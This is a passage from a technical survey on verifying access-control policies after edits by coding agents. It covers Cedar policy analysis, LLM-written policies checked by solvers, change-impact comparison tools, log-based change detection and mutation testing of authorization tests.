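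Prohibitions are harder to define than permissions, because a policy that doesn't currently let Alice review her own paper might let her once another rule is added. Gheorghiu defines a prohibition to mean that granting the permission would make every statement, including every other permission, follow from the policy.

This definition is so demanding that Gheorghiu's own sample rules for a conference do not meet it. Adding permission for Alice's review leads to a "violation" but not to every other statement. To meet the definition, the policy would need a further rule that makes every statement follow from any violation. Gheorghiu also says that two properties can each be robust while their combination is not. The paper's own theorem rules this out, because if both properties hold in every later version, so does anything that follows from them. Gheorghiu leaves a working prototype for later,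 so the work is best read as a theory.

Cedar provides a simpler guarantee of the same kind. Adding rules can only enlarge $F(q)$, so a request that a `forbid` rule blocks stays blocked. But a new `permit` rule could allow a request that Cedar had denied only for lack of one. This is a reason to write tenant isolation as a `forbid` rule, with the precautions against errors described above.

Neither guarantee covers deletion. Gheorghiu assumes that nobody retracts a rule, but a coding agent can remove a `forbid` rule as easily as add a `permit` rule. The team should therefore repeat its checks after every edit, which is quick at 75 milliseconds per question. Robust properties may be more useful while part of a policy is undecided. In Gheorghiu's example, a conference has yet to choose its chair from three people who have all submitted papers, and the organisers want to be sure beforehand that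 none of the three could review their own paper.

### Models that write policies under a verifier

An agent asked to write Cedar will usually produce valid rules that mean the wrong thing. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gave models 375 written requirements, each with a schema. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of them and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check of their meaning.

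In one of their examples, finance managers may pay invoices only during business hours, and each invoice must have approval unless the manager is on the corporate network. A model might naturally write the network exception as a separate `permit` rule. But one matching `permit` rule is enough to allow a payment, so managers on the corporate network could then pay invoices at midnight.

The checks have two main forms. Let $\text{sem}(P)$ be the set of requests that policy $P$ allows. For requests within a given scope $D$, such as all attempts to download a track, a ceiling $C$ sets the most that the policy may allow and a floor $E$ the least:

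$$\text{sem}(P) \cap D \subseteq \text{sem}(C), \qquad \text{sem}(E) \cap D \subseteq \text{sem}(P).$$

A ceiling is a security invariant, and a floor prevents the model from satisfying it by denying everything.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, AutoCedar, that creates these checks before it writes the policy. AutoCedar first splits a requirements document into sentences by fixed rules. A language model then identifies which requests each sentence governs and writes each requirement as a small Cedar statement. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each statement. AutoCedar calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved statements and locks them. A model then writes a policy, and Cedar's solver tests it. If the policy fails a ceiling check, AutoCedar prompts the model to tighten it and usually includes a request that the policy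 should have denied. If the policy fails a floor check, AutoCedar prompts the model to loosen it. The model has 20 attempts by default.

On 221 tasks with ready-made checks, AutoCedar produced a policy that passed every time, at an average cost of less than five cents. A harder test used 200 requirements, each with a correct policy that the researchers had compiled separately. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly.

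AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed their own checks. Nineteen of them were still wrong because their checks were wrong. In 17 of the 19, a floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies, so about one verified policy in twelve was too permissive.

So the quality of the result depends on who reviews the specification. Vatsa and colleagues note that joining the floors gives a policy that passes any check AutoCedar calculates, so the approved statements are nearly the policy itself. They have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. AutoCedar also checks only the actions covered in the requirements document. If the invoicing service's requirements omit exports, a rule that lets everyone export everything would pass.

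Feedback from the verifier helps more than another attempt alone. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on correct policies, and it then passed every check in 42.9% of cases. Asking it to try again added two percentage points, while showing it the failed checks and example requests raised the rate to 64.0%. A version trained further for a single invented organisation with a fixed schema solved 243 of 256 new cases without any feedback. AutoCedar generated the checks in these experiments too, so its mistakes about what a requirement means affect the scores.

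Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy built a system that writes Rego. It extracts the decision, caller, action, object and conditions from each sentence, then writes the rule and tests it. The system produced a policy that passed its tests for 50.3% of 372 statements, against 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Most of the difference arose because the single prompt returned no code for nearly four fifths of the statements. On the 77 statements for which both methods produced code, the pass rate was 90.9% for the system and 74.0% for the single prompt.

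These tests are weak evidence that a rule is correct, because the system adjusts the test requests to fit the conditions in the rule it has just written. A test can therefore pass even when the rule is wrong. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter system in which the model only fills in a fixed template and an ordinary compiler builds the policy. This prevents malformed policies, but the model can still put the wrong group in the template.

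A policy can also look thorough because it blocks too much. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a model to translate 88 written rules for an AI agent that handles medical records into Cedar, and a second model to check whether the translation kept the rules' meaning. They then replayed earlier runs of the agent against the policy. On ordinary tasks, it blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as wider coverage than an earlier hand-written set of 23 rules. But a single rule against all changes would have blocked all of these runs, and they did not measure how much useful work the agent could still do.

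### Whether to move

Moving the rules is most worthwhile when a large application's rules are scattered over many files, or when several applications share the same rules. The owners can then read the policy in one place, and a solver can check each new version in well under a second.

Moving an existing application takes a lot of work, however, because somebody has to find every check in the code, work out its purpose, and replace it with a call to the engine. Each replacement is an edit to access control, with the same risks as the agent's edit to "read invoice". The figures for AutoCedar don't include this work, because AutoCedar starts from written requirements rather than a running application.

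The move can also leave the same data or rule in two places. The engine needs to know each user's role and each invoice's company, which the database already stores. If the application keeps a second copy for the engine, an accountant who has just lost access in the database may still have it in practice until the copy is updated. To show a user the 20 latest invoices they may read, the service would normally filter them in the database query instead of having the engine check thousands of invoices one by one. The company rule then exists in both Cedar and SQL, and an agent may change only one of them.

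Some rules depend too closely on data or history to move easily. A rule such as "An accountant may approve at most €50,000 a month" needs a running total. Cedar doesn't keep a record of earlier requests, which Mondl and colleagues found limiting for agents whose actions must happen in a certain order. The application has to calculate the total and pass it to the engine, so part of the rule remains in application code.

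The invoicing service has only 12 routes, and one rule, tenant isolation, matters far more than the rest. Row-level security could enforce that rule, and a single function that looks up the 24 allowed pairs of role and route could replace the scattered role checks. The team could test that function directly and wouldn't have to learn a new language. If the service later grows to hundreds of routes, the team can run a policy engine alongside the function for a few weeks and log each request on which they disagree. The engine would take over the decisions only after somebody has explained every disagreement.

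## Comparing who has access before and after an edit

Tenant isolation and the other absolute rules catch only what somebody thought to forbid. The relative invariant can also catch changes nobody anticipated, because it holds only if $L$, the set of requests that the new version allows and the old one denied, is empty. If the access policy is written in a language such as Cedar, an SMT solver can search all possible requests for a counterexample. With ordinary code, the team can only test a sample of requests or watch what happens after release.

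### Turning two policies into one formula

Suppose the invoicing service keeps its rule for viewers in two lines of Cedar:

```
permit (principal in Role::"viewer", action == Action::"readInvoice", resource)
when { principal.company == resource.company };
```

An agent trying to cure an "access denied" error deletes the second line. To compare the two versions, a program translates each into a formula that is true for exactly the requests that the version allows. Let $v$ mean that the caller is a viewer and $r$ that the action is "read invoice", and let $c$ and $d$ be the companies of the caller and the invoice. Then

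$$\text{old} = v \land r \land (c = d), \qquad \text{new} = v \land r.$$

The edit opens a request if the new formula is true for it and the old one is false:

$$\text{new} \land \neg\,\text{old} \;=\; v \land r \land \neg(v \land r \land c = d) \;=\; v \land r \land c \neq d.$$

The solver looks for values that make this true. It might return a viewer named Ana at company A and invoice 512 at company B. The team can then send Ana's request for that invoice to both versions to see the difference. Swapping the formulas gives $\text{old} \land \neg\,\text{new}$, which would need $v \land r$ to be both true and false. The solver proves that no request satisfies it, so nobody loses access.

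If the policy also contained the `forbid` rule that keeps companies apart, deleting the condition would grant no new access, because that rule would still block Ana. So the formulas should cover the whole policy, not just the rule the agent changed.

In practice the formulas are longer, and the translation is easy to get wrong. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework for building such comparisons for Cedar. The formula doesn't fix the names, attributes or groups of the user and the invoice. The solver may choose any values for them, so one finite formula can cover any number of companies and invoices.

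The same freedom lets the solver choose impossible values. Cutler and colleagues show that it might place teams A and B inside each other. Ruling out such circles for every possible team would make the question undecidable, so the solver might never finish. SymCert rules them out only for the users, groups and objects that the policies can reach. It then removes any remaining circles from the solver's answer and reduces the answer to a finite set of records.

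Torlak proved in Lean that, if the solver is correct, SymCert returns "no such request" only when none exists, and every request it returns is a real counterexample. The proofs exposed subtle bugs that the shortcuts for keeping the formulas small had caused during development.

On eight example applications, the typical question took less than 20 milliseconds to translate and less than 40 to solve. The slowest application, with 15 policies, needed seven seconds for all 448 questions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now runs a version rewritten in Rust and tests it daily against the original.

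### From Margrave to Cedar's comparison tool

The idea is about twenty years old. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes an administrator who hurriedly changes a policy because sensitive information has appeared on a public web page. Reloading the page confirms that the information is gone, but does not show what else the change did.

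The tool Margrave turns an XACML policy into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions (such as "is the caller a student?") that ends in a decision. To compare two policies, Margrave follows both diagrams together and records the pair of decisions at the end of each path.

In one Margrave example, a university wants teaching assistants to handle internal grades, but a careless edit gives them all the rights faculty have. Margrave lists eight newly permitted combinations of role, action and type of grade. Four involve external grades, so an attentive reader could spot the mistake without having written any rules about grades.

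All eight combinations went from "not applicable" to "permit". The old policy had not given the assistants access, but a search for changes from "deny" to "permit" would have missed all eight. Cedar avoids this problem by having only two decisions.

Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of a working conference-management program. It loaded the policy in about two seconds and compared two versions in two milliseconds. But Margrave handles only part of XACML. It also needs a separate yes-or-no variable for each value of each attribute, so a rule that compares the caller's company with the invoice's would need variables for every company. SMT formulas can express that comparison directly. Margheri and colleagues, whose FACPL tools also analyse the impact of changes, consider SMT solvers more effective in practice than decision diagrams.

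Amazon applied solvers on a much larger scale with Zelkova, which analyses the policies that control access to AWS resources. According to Torlak, Zelkova runs a billion times a day. The policy language is much simpler than Cedar, without nested expressions or a hierarchy of groups, but its text patterns are hard to translate. Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so a clean result is reliable, but a reported problem may be a false alarm.

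AWS customers can run the relative check through IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova. Since 2023 it has offered a "no new access" check, which compares the current policy with the edited one and returns a pass or a fail. A team can run it automatically on every proposed edit. Because the check compares only those two documents, it does not work out a user's total access when several policies apply.

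AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source command that sorts each pair of Cedar policies into one of four classes, separately for each combination of caller type, action and object type.

| Result | Meaning | "No new access" |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Both versions allow the same requests | Holds |
| Less permissive | The new version only takes access away | Holds |
| More permissive | The new version only adds access | Fails |
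| Incomparable | The new version adds some access and removes some | Fails |

The command can also catch edits that restrict access too much. In AWS's example, a developer splits one long rule in a photo-sharing application into three shorter ones. The new version looks equivalent but is less permissive, because a new `forbid` rule keeps owners from seeing their own private photos. AWS describes the command as a reference implementation for learning and prototypes, so a team that wants to use it to block edits will probably have to do some of the engineering itself.

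### Counting how much an edit opens

A result of "more permissive" could mean that the new policy allows one extra request or a billion. Quacky, a research tool that William Eiers and colleagues presented in 2022, measures how much more permissive a policy is. It translates cloud access policies into formulas and passes them to a model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions instead of finding just one. A pattern such as "any file name" has infinitely many solutions, so Quacky counts only names up to a chosen length.

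Counting the combinations of user, route and invoice that an edit opens can be useful because edits that open a similar number of grid cells can differ greatly in how much access they give. Suppose the invoicing service has 1,000 companies, each with 10 users and 500 invoices. The agent's edit to "read invoice" opened three of the grid's 84 cells, but it lets 10,000 users each read the invoices of 999 other companies, which opens about 5 billion pairs of user and invoice. A new role that may use four routes within its own company would open four cells. If each company has one person in that role, the four routes open at most 2 million combinations of user, route and invoice.

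A team could use such counts to decide which edits to review first, but an edit with a small count can still be dangerous. An edit that lets one viewer create an admin account allows very few new requests, but one of them is enough to take over a company's data. Quacky counts possible requests instead of existing records, so its totals depend partly on the chosen length.

### Where a proof can mislead

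The proofs for Cedar assume that the data are complete, so that every user and object mentioned has a record. Torlak explains that almost every interesting property would fail without this assumption. But because the proofs don't cover missing records, they could miss the effect of an ordinary tidying edit when a record is missing.

Suppose an agent moves the company condition out of the `permit` rule and into a separate `forbid` rule. On complete data, both versions allow the same requests, and the solver proves them equivalent. But if the service sends Cedar an invoice's number without its record, the company condition raises an error in both versions, and Cedar skips any rule that raises an error. The old version then denies the request because its only `permit` rule is skipped, while the new version skips the `forbid` rule and allows the request.

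A later change to the schema can also grant access that the comparison missed. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a developer merges two rules, one for writing to a code repository and one for triage, into a single rule for any action in either group. The versions are equivalent until somebody adds an action to the "write" group in the schema, because only the merged rule covers the new action.

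With the merged rule, an agent could therefore grant access by editing only the schema. AWS's example command takes two policy files but only one schema, so it would find no difference. A safer comparison would translate each version with its own schema and treat any action missing from the old schema as denied.

The formulas also cover every possible assignment of roles, so they don't depend on who holds which role today. If an agent's database script makes every viewer an admin, the comparison still passes because the policy has not changed.

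### Comparing versions of ordinary code

In the original invoicing service, the company check is a line inside a route. Solvers can analyse some code like this, as Near and Jackson's tool Space did for Ruby on Rails, but loops, database queries and outside libraries soon make it impractical. The team can instead run both versions and send them the same generated requests:

```
build the old version and the new version
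for each generated case:
    load the same companies, users and invoices into both
    for each request:
        send it to both versions
        report it if the old version denied it and the new one allowed it
        end this case if the decisions differ
```

The last line is there because a write that only one version accepts leaves the two databases different, and that difference alone would make later replies differ. Disselkoen and colleagues test Cedar's engine on the same principle.

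The old version acts as the oracle, so nobody has to specify the right answer to each request. The requests must cover the new version's routes, including any the edit added, or an unprotected new route will go untested.

A replay that finds no difference is much weaker evidence than a solver's proof because, like any random test, it checks only the inputs its generator produces.

The same approach works for configuration changes. Xiang (2021), in *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation*, generated test programs from a system's existing code. Before an administrator deploys a change, these programs list the requests that the change would newly allow or deny. The programs revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities in ready-made packages of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and the website system Drupal.

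A cheaper method is to store the whole table of decisions as a text file beside the code. After each edit, a script sends one request for each cell and writes the file again. The agent's edit would then show up like this:

```
- read invoice | viewer, another company     | deny
+ read invoice | viewer, another company     | allow
- read invoice | accountant, another company | deny
+ read invoice | accountant, another company | allow
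- read invoice | admin, another company      | deny
+ read invoice | admin, another company      | allow
```

A reviewer can understand this without reading any code, and the file stays manageable for larger programs. An application with 220 routes, the median in Duarte and colleagues' collection, would need 1,540 lines to cover seven kinds of caller, but a reviewer would see only the lines that changed. However, one request per cell cannot reveal a hole that affects only some invoices, so the table needs a separate row for each invoice status that might affect access.

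### Learning who has access from the logs

Some systems spread their access rules over so many components that the rules are hard to test before release. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents P-DIFF, a tool that examines the results afterwards. It reads access logs, in which each entry records who tried to do what to which object and whether the attempt succeeded.

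P-DIFF organises the log entries into a decision tree, with branches such as "is the address under /proj?". Each branch ends in a timeline of "allow" and "deny" decisions, instead of the single fixed decision used in an ordinary decision tree, so the tree can record that a folder was private until May and public afterwards. P-DIFF chooses the branches that explain the log with the fewest policy changes. When a new entry contradicts the tree, P-DIFF reports the apparent change to an administrator, who confirms or rejects it.

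The researchers tested P-DIFF on logs from five systems. They trained it on the first 70% of the period each log covered and used it to look for changes in the rest.

| System | Changes | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Research centre's web server | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| University course website | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| Software company's firewall | 21 | 18 | 4 |
| Research group's website | 17 | 17 | 0 |
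| Total | 99 | 93 | 12 |

Recall was therefore 94%, and precision, the share of reports that were right, was 89%. Only Wikipedia's changes were real. For the other four systems, Xiang and colleagues generated random changes and replaced the results in the logs to match. The totals also combine changes that loosen access with changes that tighten it, so 94% is not the detection rate for loosening alone.

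Most of the misses involved objects that people rarely open, because P-DIFF had too few entries to learn a rule for them. False alarms had a similar cause. In one case, P-DIFF inferred that a whole folder was private because access to two of its files had been denied. It then reported a change when somebody opened a third file in the folder that had always been public.

Shen, one of P-DIFF's developers, points out that it can report a loosening only after somebody has used the new access. In the invoicing service, the first alert would come after a customer had already read another company's invoice. The log would also have to record both the customer's company and the invoice's, since an ordinary web log shows only a user and an address. P-DIFF is therefore poorly suited to deciding whether to accept an edit, but it is useful for catching loosenings that earlier checks miss.

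P-DIFF can also help after a breach. For 283 of 303 requests that a change had newly allowed, it identified the right change from the log. An investigator who knows when access opened up can look for the edit that caused it.

### Approving a loosening that somebody wanted

The owners will often want the new access. Suppose they ask for an auditor role that may use four read routes within the auditor's own company. The grid gains 24 cells, 12 for auditors from the same company and 12 for auditors from another, and the new version allows access in four of them. The relative check fails and lists the four new permissions, while tenant isolation still passes.

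| Edit | New permissions | Tenant isolation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tidied, same access | 0 | Passes | Goes ahead |
| Auditor may use four routes in own company | 4 | Passes | A named person approves it |
| Viewer gets all of an admin's routes in own company | 8 | Passes | A named person rejects it |
| Auditor rule without the company condition | 8 | Fails | Blocked |
| Agent's edit to "read invoice" | 3 | Fails | Blocked |

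The auditor's four routes and the viewer's eight look the same to a program because both add access within one company. A named person with the authority to speak for the owners should therefore make the decision, and the team should record it.

The approval should also cover specific permissions instead of the edit in general. Fisler and colleagues showed that a program can check statements about a change alone, such as "this change does not affect external grades", even if the policy as a whole has never met any stated requirement. Let $G$ be the set of requests that the approver has agreed to open. The check then becomes

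$$L \subseteq G, \quad \text{or equivalently: no request satisfies } \text{new} \land \neg\,\text{old} \land \neg G.$$

For the auditor role, $G$ contains requests by auditors to use the four routes on their own company's data. If the agent later revises its edit and opens a fifth route, the check fails again, and nobody can extend the old approval to cover it. The approver also should not be able to waive tenant isolation, because the owners would have to change that rule separately.

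This arrangement depends on the approver reading the list. If the check flags 40 edits a month and one is a mistake, an approver who accepts everything is right 39 times out of 40. Approvers learn to say yes because rejecting a good edit brings a complaint the same day, while approving a bad one may bring none. The record will still show a named person's approval, which may make others less likely to check the edit themselves.

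Xiang and colleagues considered 25 changes in 4.2 days, or about six a day, a reasonable load for Wikipedia's administrators. A team running several coding agents could easily face more. It can reduce the number by comparing whole policies, so that harmless rearrangements aren't flagged, and by grouping the permissions that belong to one new role. It can also show the approver a concrete request, such as "A viewer at company A can now read company B's invoices", which is harder to approve carelessly than a changed line of code. These remedies are plausible, but a team would have to add some bad edits to the queue to find out whether its approvers catch them.

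### Holes that were there before

A relative check takes the old version as its standard, so it cannot find the old version's mistakes. If the intended policy stays the same, every wrongly allowed request in the new version was either wrong already or opened by the edit:

$$\text{Vuln}_{\text{new}} \subseteq \text{Vuln}_{\text{old}} \cup L.$$

When $L$ is empty, the edit has added no vulnerability, but existing ones may remain. The vulnerability in Apache InLong's "forceDelete" was open for more than three years, and a relative check would have passed every edit that left it unchanged. Shen describes a similar problem, in which tests generated from an existing policy can preserve its errors by treating them as correct.

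A mistaken approval has the same effect. If somebody approves the agent's edit to "read invoice" on Monday, Monday's version becomes the standard, and Tuesday's comparison no longer reports that other companies can read the invoices. The tenant isolation rule would keep failing until somebody removed that access, so the team needs both kinds of check. It should also run the absolute rules on the existing version before relying on comparisons.

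Approved changes can also add up. Ten edits may each give accountants one more permission for a good reason, and together leave them with nearly all of an admin's powers. Comparing each version only with the one before won't show the total. The same tools can compare any two versions, so the team can compare today's version with the one from six months ago and ask the owners whether they still want all the access added since.

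## Measuring the tests by weakening the code on purpose

If the tenant isolation test passes every day, the invoicing service may be keeping its companies' data apart, or the test may never send the request that would expose a hole. The team can find out by adding a hole on purpose and checking that the test fails. Mutation testing does this systematically, with many faulty copies, or mutants, of the code or policy. Hriţcu and colleagues planted six such bugs to compare their generators for noninterference tests.

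### One weakening at a time

The procedure is short:

```
check that every invariant passes on the unchanged code
for each weakening:
    apply it to a fresh copy of the code
    start the copy, then run the ordinary tests and the invariants
    record which of them fail, and discard the copy
for each weakening that no invariant detected:
    add a test that detects it, or record why none is needed
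```

Each mutant is a copy of the code with only one weakening, so the team knows what caused a failure. A mutant that doesn't start does not count as detected. The most useful mutants pass all the ordinary tests, because an agent's edit with the same flaw would pass them too. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, where they check security tests with vulnerable mutants that still work normally.

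The table lists seven weakenings applied to the invoicing service. The assumed policy lets viewers read and list invoices, lets accountants also edit and export them, and lets only admins delete them.

| Weakening | Example | Who gets in | Cells opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a check | "Read invoice" loses its only check, which compares companies | Anyone | 4 |
| Widen a role list | "Edit invoice" accepts viewers | Viewers in the same company | 1 |
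| Drop the tenant filter | The query behind "list invoices" loses its company condition | Users from other companies | 3 |
| Turn "and" into "or" | "Delete invoice" requires the right company or the right role | Everyone in the company, and other companies' admins | 3 |
| Swap permit and forbid | The Cedar rule that keeps companies apart becomes a `permit` rule | Users from other companies, on every route | 36 |
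| Check after the effect | "Delete invoice" deletes the invoice, then checks the caller | Anyone, although the reply is "access denied" | 6 |
| Remove a route from the protected group | "Export invoices" leaves the group of routes that share the login, company and role checks | Anyone | 5 |

The stored table of decisions from the previous section would miss the late check on "delete invoice", because a script that records only the replies would still write "deny" in all six cells. A test that reads the database afterwards would detect the late check.

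Random tests can also miss a mutant by chance. The widened role list opens one cell in 84, so a run of 100 random requests has about a 30% chance of missing it. With 400 requests the chance is under 1%, so the team should send several hundred requests before treating a mutant as undetected.

If the rules are written in a policy language, a program can generate the mutants from them. *A Generic Metamodel For Security Policies Mutation* (Mouelhi, Fleurey and Baudry, 2008) defines operators that work in any rule-based language. They change a rule's type (from prohibition to permission, for example), replace one of its parameters, add a rule or remove one. The effect of an operator depends on the language. In a role-based policy, replacing a parameter might make a student the director of a library. In a language whose rules also name a context, it might let students borrow books on holidays instead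 of working days.

### The mutation score and the survivors

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, for example because the code checks the same condition twice. No test can detect these equivalent mutants, so they shouldn't count. If $M$ is the number of mutants, $E$ the number of equivalent ones and $D$ the number detected, then

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{D}{M - E}.$$

Suppose the team makes 50 mutants of the invoicing service. Four are equivalent to the original code, and the tests detect 42 of the other 46. The score is 42/46, or 91%, and four non-equivalent mutants survive.

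One surviving mutant is in "email invoice", a route that sends an invoice to whatever address the caller types in. The mutant sends the email before checking the caller's company, then returns "access denied" and changes no stored rows. The tenant isolation test only searches replies for markers and compares rows, so it passes even though a user at company A has just emailed company B's invoice to themselves.

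The code of "email invoice" was correct before the team weakened it, so reading the code would not have exposed this gap in the tests. The team can close the gap by running the service with a stand-in mail server that records each message, then searching the messages for markers. The same stand-in lets the team test the nightly export, which is also sent by email.

| Survivor | Why the tests miss it | What the team does |
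|---|---|---|
| "Email invoice" checks the company after sending | No test reads outgoing email | Records the messages and searches them |
| The dashboard total includes other companies' invoices | A total contains no marker | Compares a run with B's invoices to one without |
| Suspended users can still use the service | The generator creates only active users | Generates suspended users too |
| Accountants can approve invoices they wrote | No invariant forbids it | Asks the owners whether one should |

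The last survivor exposes a rule that the code enforced but nobody had written down. An agent could have removed it without failing any test. If the owners still want the rule, they add it to the invariants.

### Covering every rule is not enough

Tests that check only permitted requests cannot detect a mutant that only loosens access. In 2007, Yves Le Traon, Tejeddine Mouelhi and Benoit Baudry studied this using policy mutants in a library management program, and concluded that access rules need their own tests. A team can adapt some of these from the program's existing functional tests. *Transforming and selecting functional test cases for security policy testing* describes a method that uses policy mutants to help do this, and three case studies gave it initial support.

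A team might instead measure its tests by coverage, the share of access rules that took part in at least one decision during testing. In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, Martin and Xie compared coverage with mutation scores for 11 XACML policies. They defined 11 mutation operators. Eight make a rule, policy or group of policies always apply or never apply, two change how the engine settles conflicts, and one reverses a rule's decision. The operators produced 906 mutants, which Martin and Xie tested with three sets of requests for each policy.

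| Requests | Average number per policy | Average rule coverage | Average share of mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| The fewest random ones kept for the same coverage | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| Generated with Margrave | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

The requests generated with Margrave, the policy comparison tool from the previous section, covered nearly every rule but missed about two fifths of the mutants. For one policy from Fedora, a system for managing digital collections, the random requests covered 92% of the rules and detected 20% of the mutants.

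In the invoicing service, for example, when an accountant opens an invoice from their own company, the request runs the company check, so the check counts as covered. If the team deletes the check, that request still gets the same answer. Only a request from another company gets a different one.

The percentages are probably too low, because Martin and Xie divided by all the mutants, including equivalent ones. Their requests detected fewer than 11% of the mutants that changed how the engine settles conflicts, and they suspected that many of these were equivalent.

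The percentages also overstate how many mutants invariant tests would catch. Martin and Xie counted a mutant as detected if any request got a different response from the one the original policy gave. An invariant test has no original policy to compare against, so it catches a mutant only if the wrong decision violates the invariant. For example, a tenant-isolation test would pass on the mutant that lets viewers edit their own company's invoices. The policies were also small, with at most 15 rules each.

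### Scoring the invariants

The same method can measure how well a set of properties detects faults in a policy, without any test requests. Martin, Xie and Hu (*Assessing Quality of Policy Properties in Verification of Access Control Policies*, 2007) tested nine properties on two versions of the policy for Continue, a program that manages academic conferences. They made one mutant for each policy rule by reversing the rule's decision, then used Margrave to check whether the properties still held. The properties detected 72 of 298 mutants of the first version and 76 of 306 of the second, about a quarter each time.

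Most of the surviving mutants behind these low scores removed access rather than adding it. In one, an administrator could no longer see whether a committee member was the chair. The properties were better at detecting leaks. For example, the property that people without a role may see only general conference information failed on many mutants. A team that cares mostly about loosening should therefore score the loosening and tightening mutants separately. A low score on the tightening mutants means the team needs more of the matching permissions described earlier.

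One of the nine properties failed on the first version before any mutation, so it couldn't detect mutants of that version. The procedure therefore checks the unchanged code first.

A smaller example from the same paper shows how a perfect score can mislead. A university's policy has one rule that lets faculty view and assign grades and another that lets students receive them. Martin and colleagues started with three properties: students can't assign grades, faculty can, and nobody can both assign and receive them. Reversing either rule only takes access away, so neither prohibition can fail. The faculty property detected one mutant. Martin and colleagues then added a property that students can receive their grades, which detected the other mutant and brought the score to 100%.

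The university could delete both prohibitions and keep its perfect score. Martin and colleagues accept that a property can be necessary even if it detects no mutants, and call for other mutation operators. The mutants missing here are those that add access, such as a new rule that lets students assign grades.

### A route that never had a check

Most mutation operators need an existing check to delete, widen or reverse. If an agent adds a thirteenth route to the invoicing service without any checks, these operators have nothing to change there. A score of 100% on the first 12 routes therefore doesn't show whether the tests would detect the unprotected one.

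An experiment by Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon, in *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, illustrates this bias. They tested policies for a library, a hospital, an auction site and a meeting system, each with 37 to 130 rules. One of their strategies amounted to one request per rule and used on average 17% of the possible requests. For three of the four policies, it detected more mutants than the same number of random requests, and for the fourth it detected about as many.

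Pretschner and colleagues could not really explain this success. They had expected requests that no rule mentions to be just as likely to expose faults, and they suspected that using mutants had affected some of their results. That suspicion seems right, because five of their six operators change an existing rule, which favours requests aimed at existing rules. In the hospital policy, one role appeared in no rule, so the program that made the mutants ignored it, and testing that role's requests could not raise the score.

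The remedy is to generate unprotected routes as mutants. A script can register a copy of each of the 12 routes at a new address, with all the checks removed. If the team's tests use a handwritten list of the original 12 routes, they detect none of the new mutants, and the score falls from 42/46 to 42/58, or 72%. If the tests get their list from the web framework, the test of the denial-by-default rule fails for every copy, because nobody has granted access to it, and the score is 54/58, or 93%.

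The script should add routes in every way the program allows, including scheduled jobs and WebSockets, which the agents in DryRun's test left unprotected. In some mutants, the new route should also come with a grant and a login check, because an agent that adds a route may well add both. The test for denial by default would pass on these mutants, and only a request from another company would expose them. They test whether the generator can send valid requests to a route added after the generator was written.

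### Mutants written by language models

Mechanical operators make small changes that often don't look like an agent's edits. A language model can write more realistic mutants from a description of the problem. In 2025, Christopher Foster, Mark Harman and colleagues at Meta described ACH, a system that does this for privacy. ACH first uses a model to write a fault that could weaken privacy and that the existing tests don't detect. It then uses a model to write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

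Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) in its Android apps and other products, producing 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Engineers working on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, but judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy. So the model often wrote tests that didn't address the concern it was given, although engineers found many of them useful. The acceptance rate reflects the engineers' opinions, not how many real privacy faults the tests later prevented.

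In later work, Meta's researchers distinguished hardening tests from catching tests. A hardening test, like those ACH generates, passes today and guards against faults in future edits. A catching test is meant to fail on a faulty edit that is still under review. Catching tests have the same problem as the relative invariant, because a failure may only mean that the change in behavior was intentional.

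For the invoicing service, the team could have a coding agent resolve a series of "access denied" complaints in a scratch copy of the code, and keep every edit that grants too much access as a mutant. These mutants would resemble the mistakes the team is worried about, and collecting them would also show roughly how often its agent makes them. The team could also create realistic mutants by undoing old security fixes. However, if one model writes both the mutants and the tests, it may overlook the same kinds of flaw in both, so mechanical mutation operators are still worth using.

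### What a high score is worth

In 2014, René Just and colleagues examined how well mutants represent real faults, using 357 faults from five open-source Java programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even when the suites covered the same code. For 73% of the faults, ordinary mutation operators produced a mutant similar enough to the fault that the same tests detected both.

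A later study, by Mike Papadakis, Donghwan Shin and others in 2018, found that mutation scores correlated only weakly with the detection of real faults when the test suites were the same size. Still, the suites with the highest scores detected significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Improving the tests to detect more mutants therefore seems worthwhile, but a difference between 85% and 91% is only weak evidence that one suite will detect more real faults than another.

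Vulnerabilities may be harder to imitate than ordinary faults. *On the Coupling between Vulnerabilities and LLM-generated Mutants*, by Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, studies this with mutants from CodeBERT, an early language model for code. In a related 2023 paper, the same researchers found mutants that imitated 25 of 45 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, but only 3.9% of the mutants did so. The vulnerabilities varied in kind, so the result is at best a rough guide for access control.

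Some of the failed repairs in BAC-BENCH added a check that stopped nobody, like the one in XWiki. The seven weakenings in the table include no such mutant. The team could add some by making a check read a missing field, or by making it compare the invoice's company with the company named in the request instead of the caller's own.

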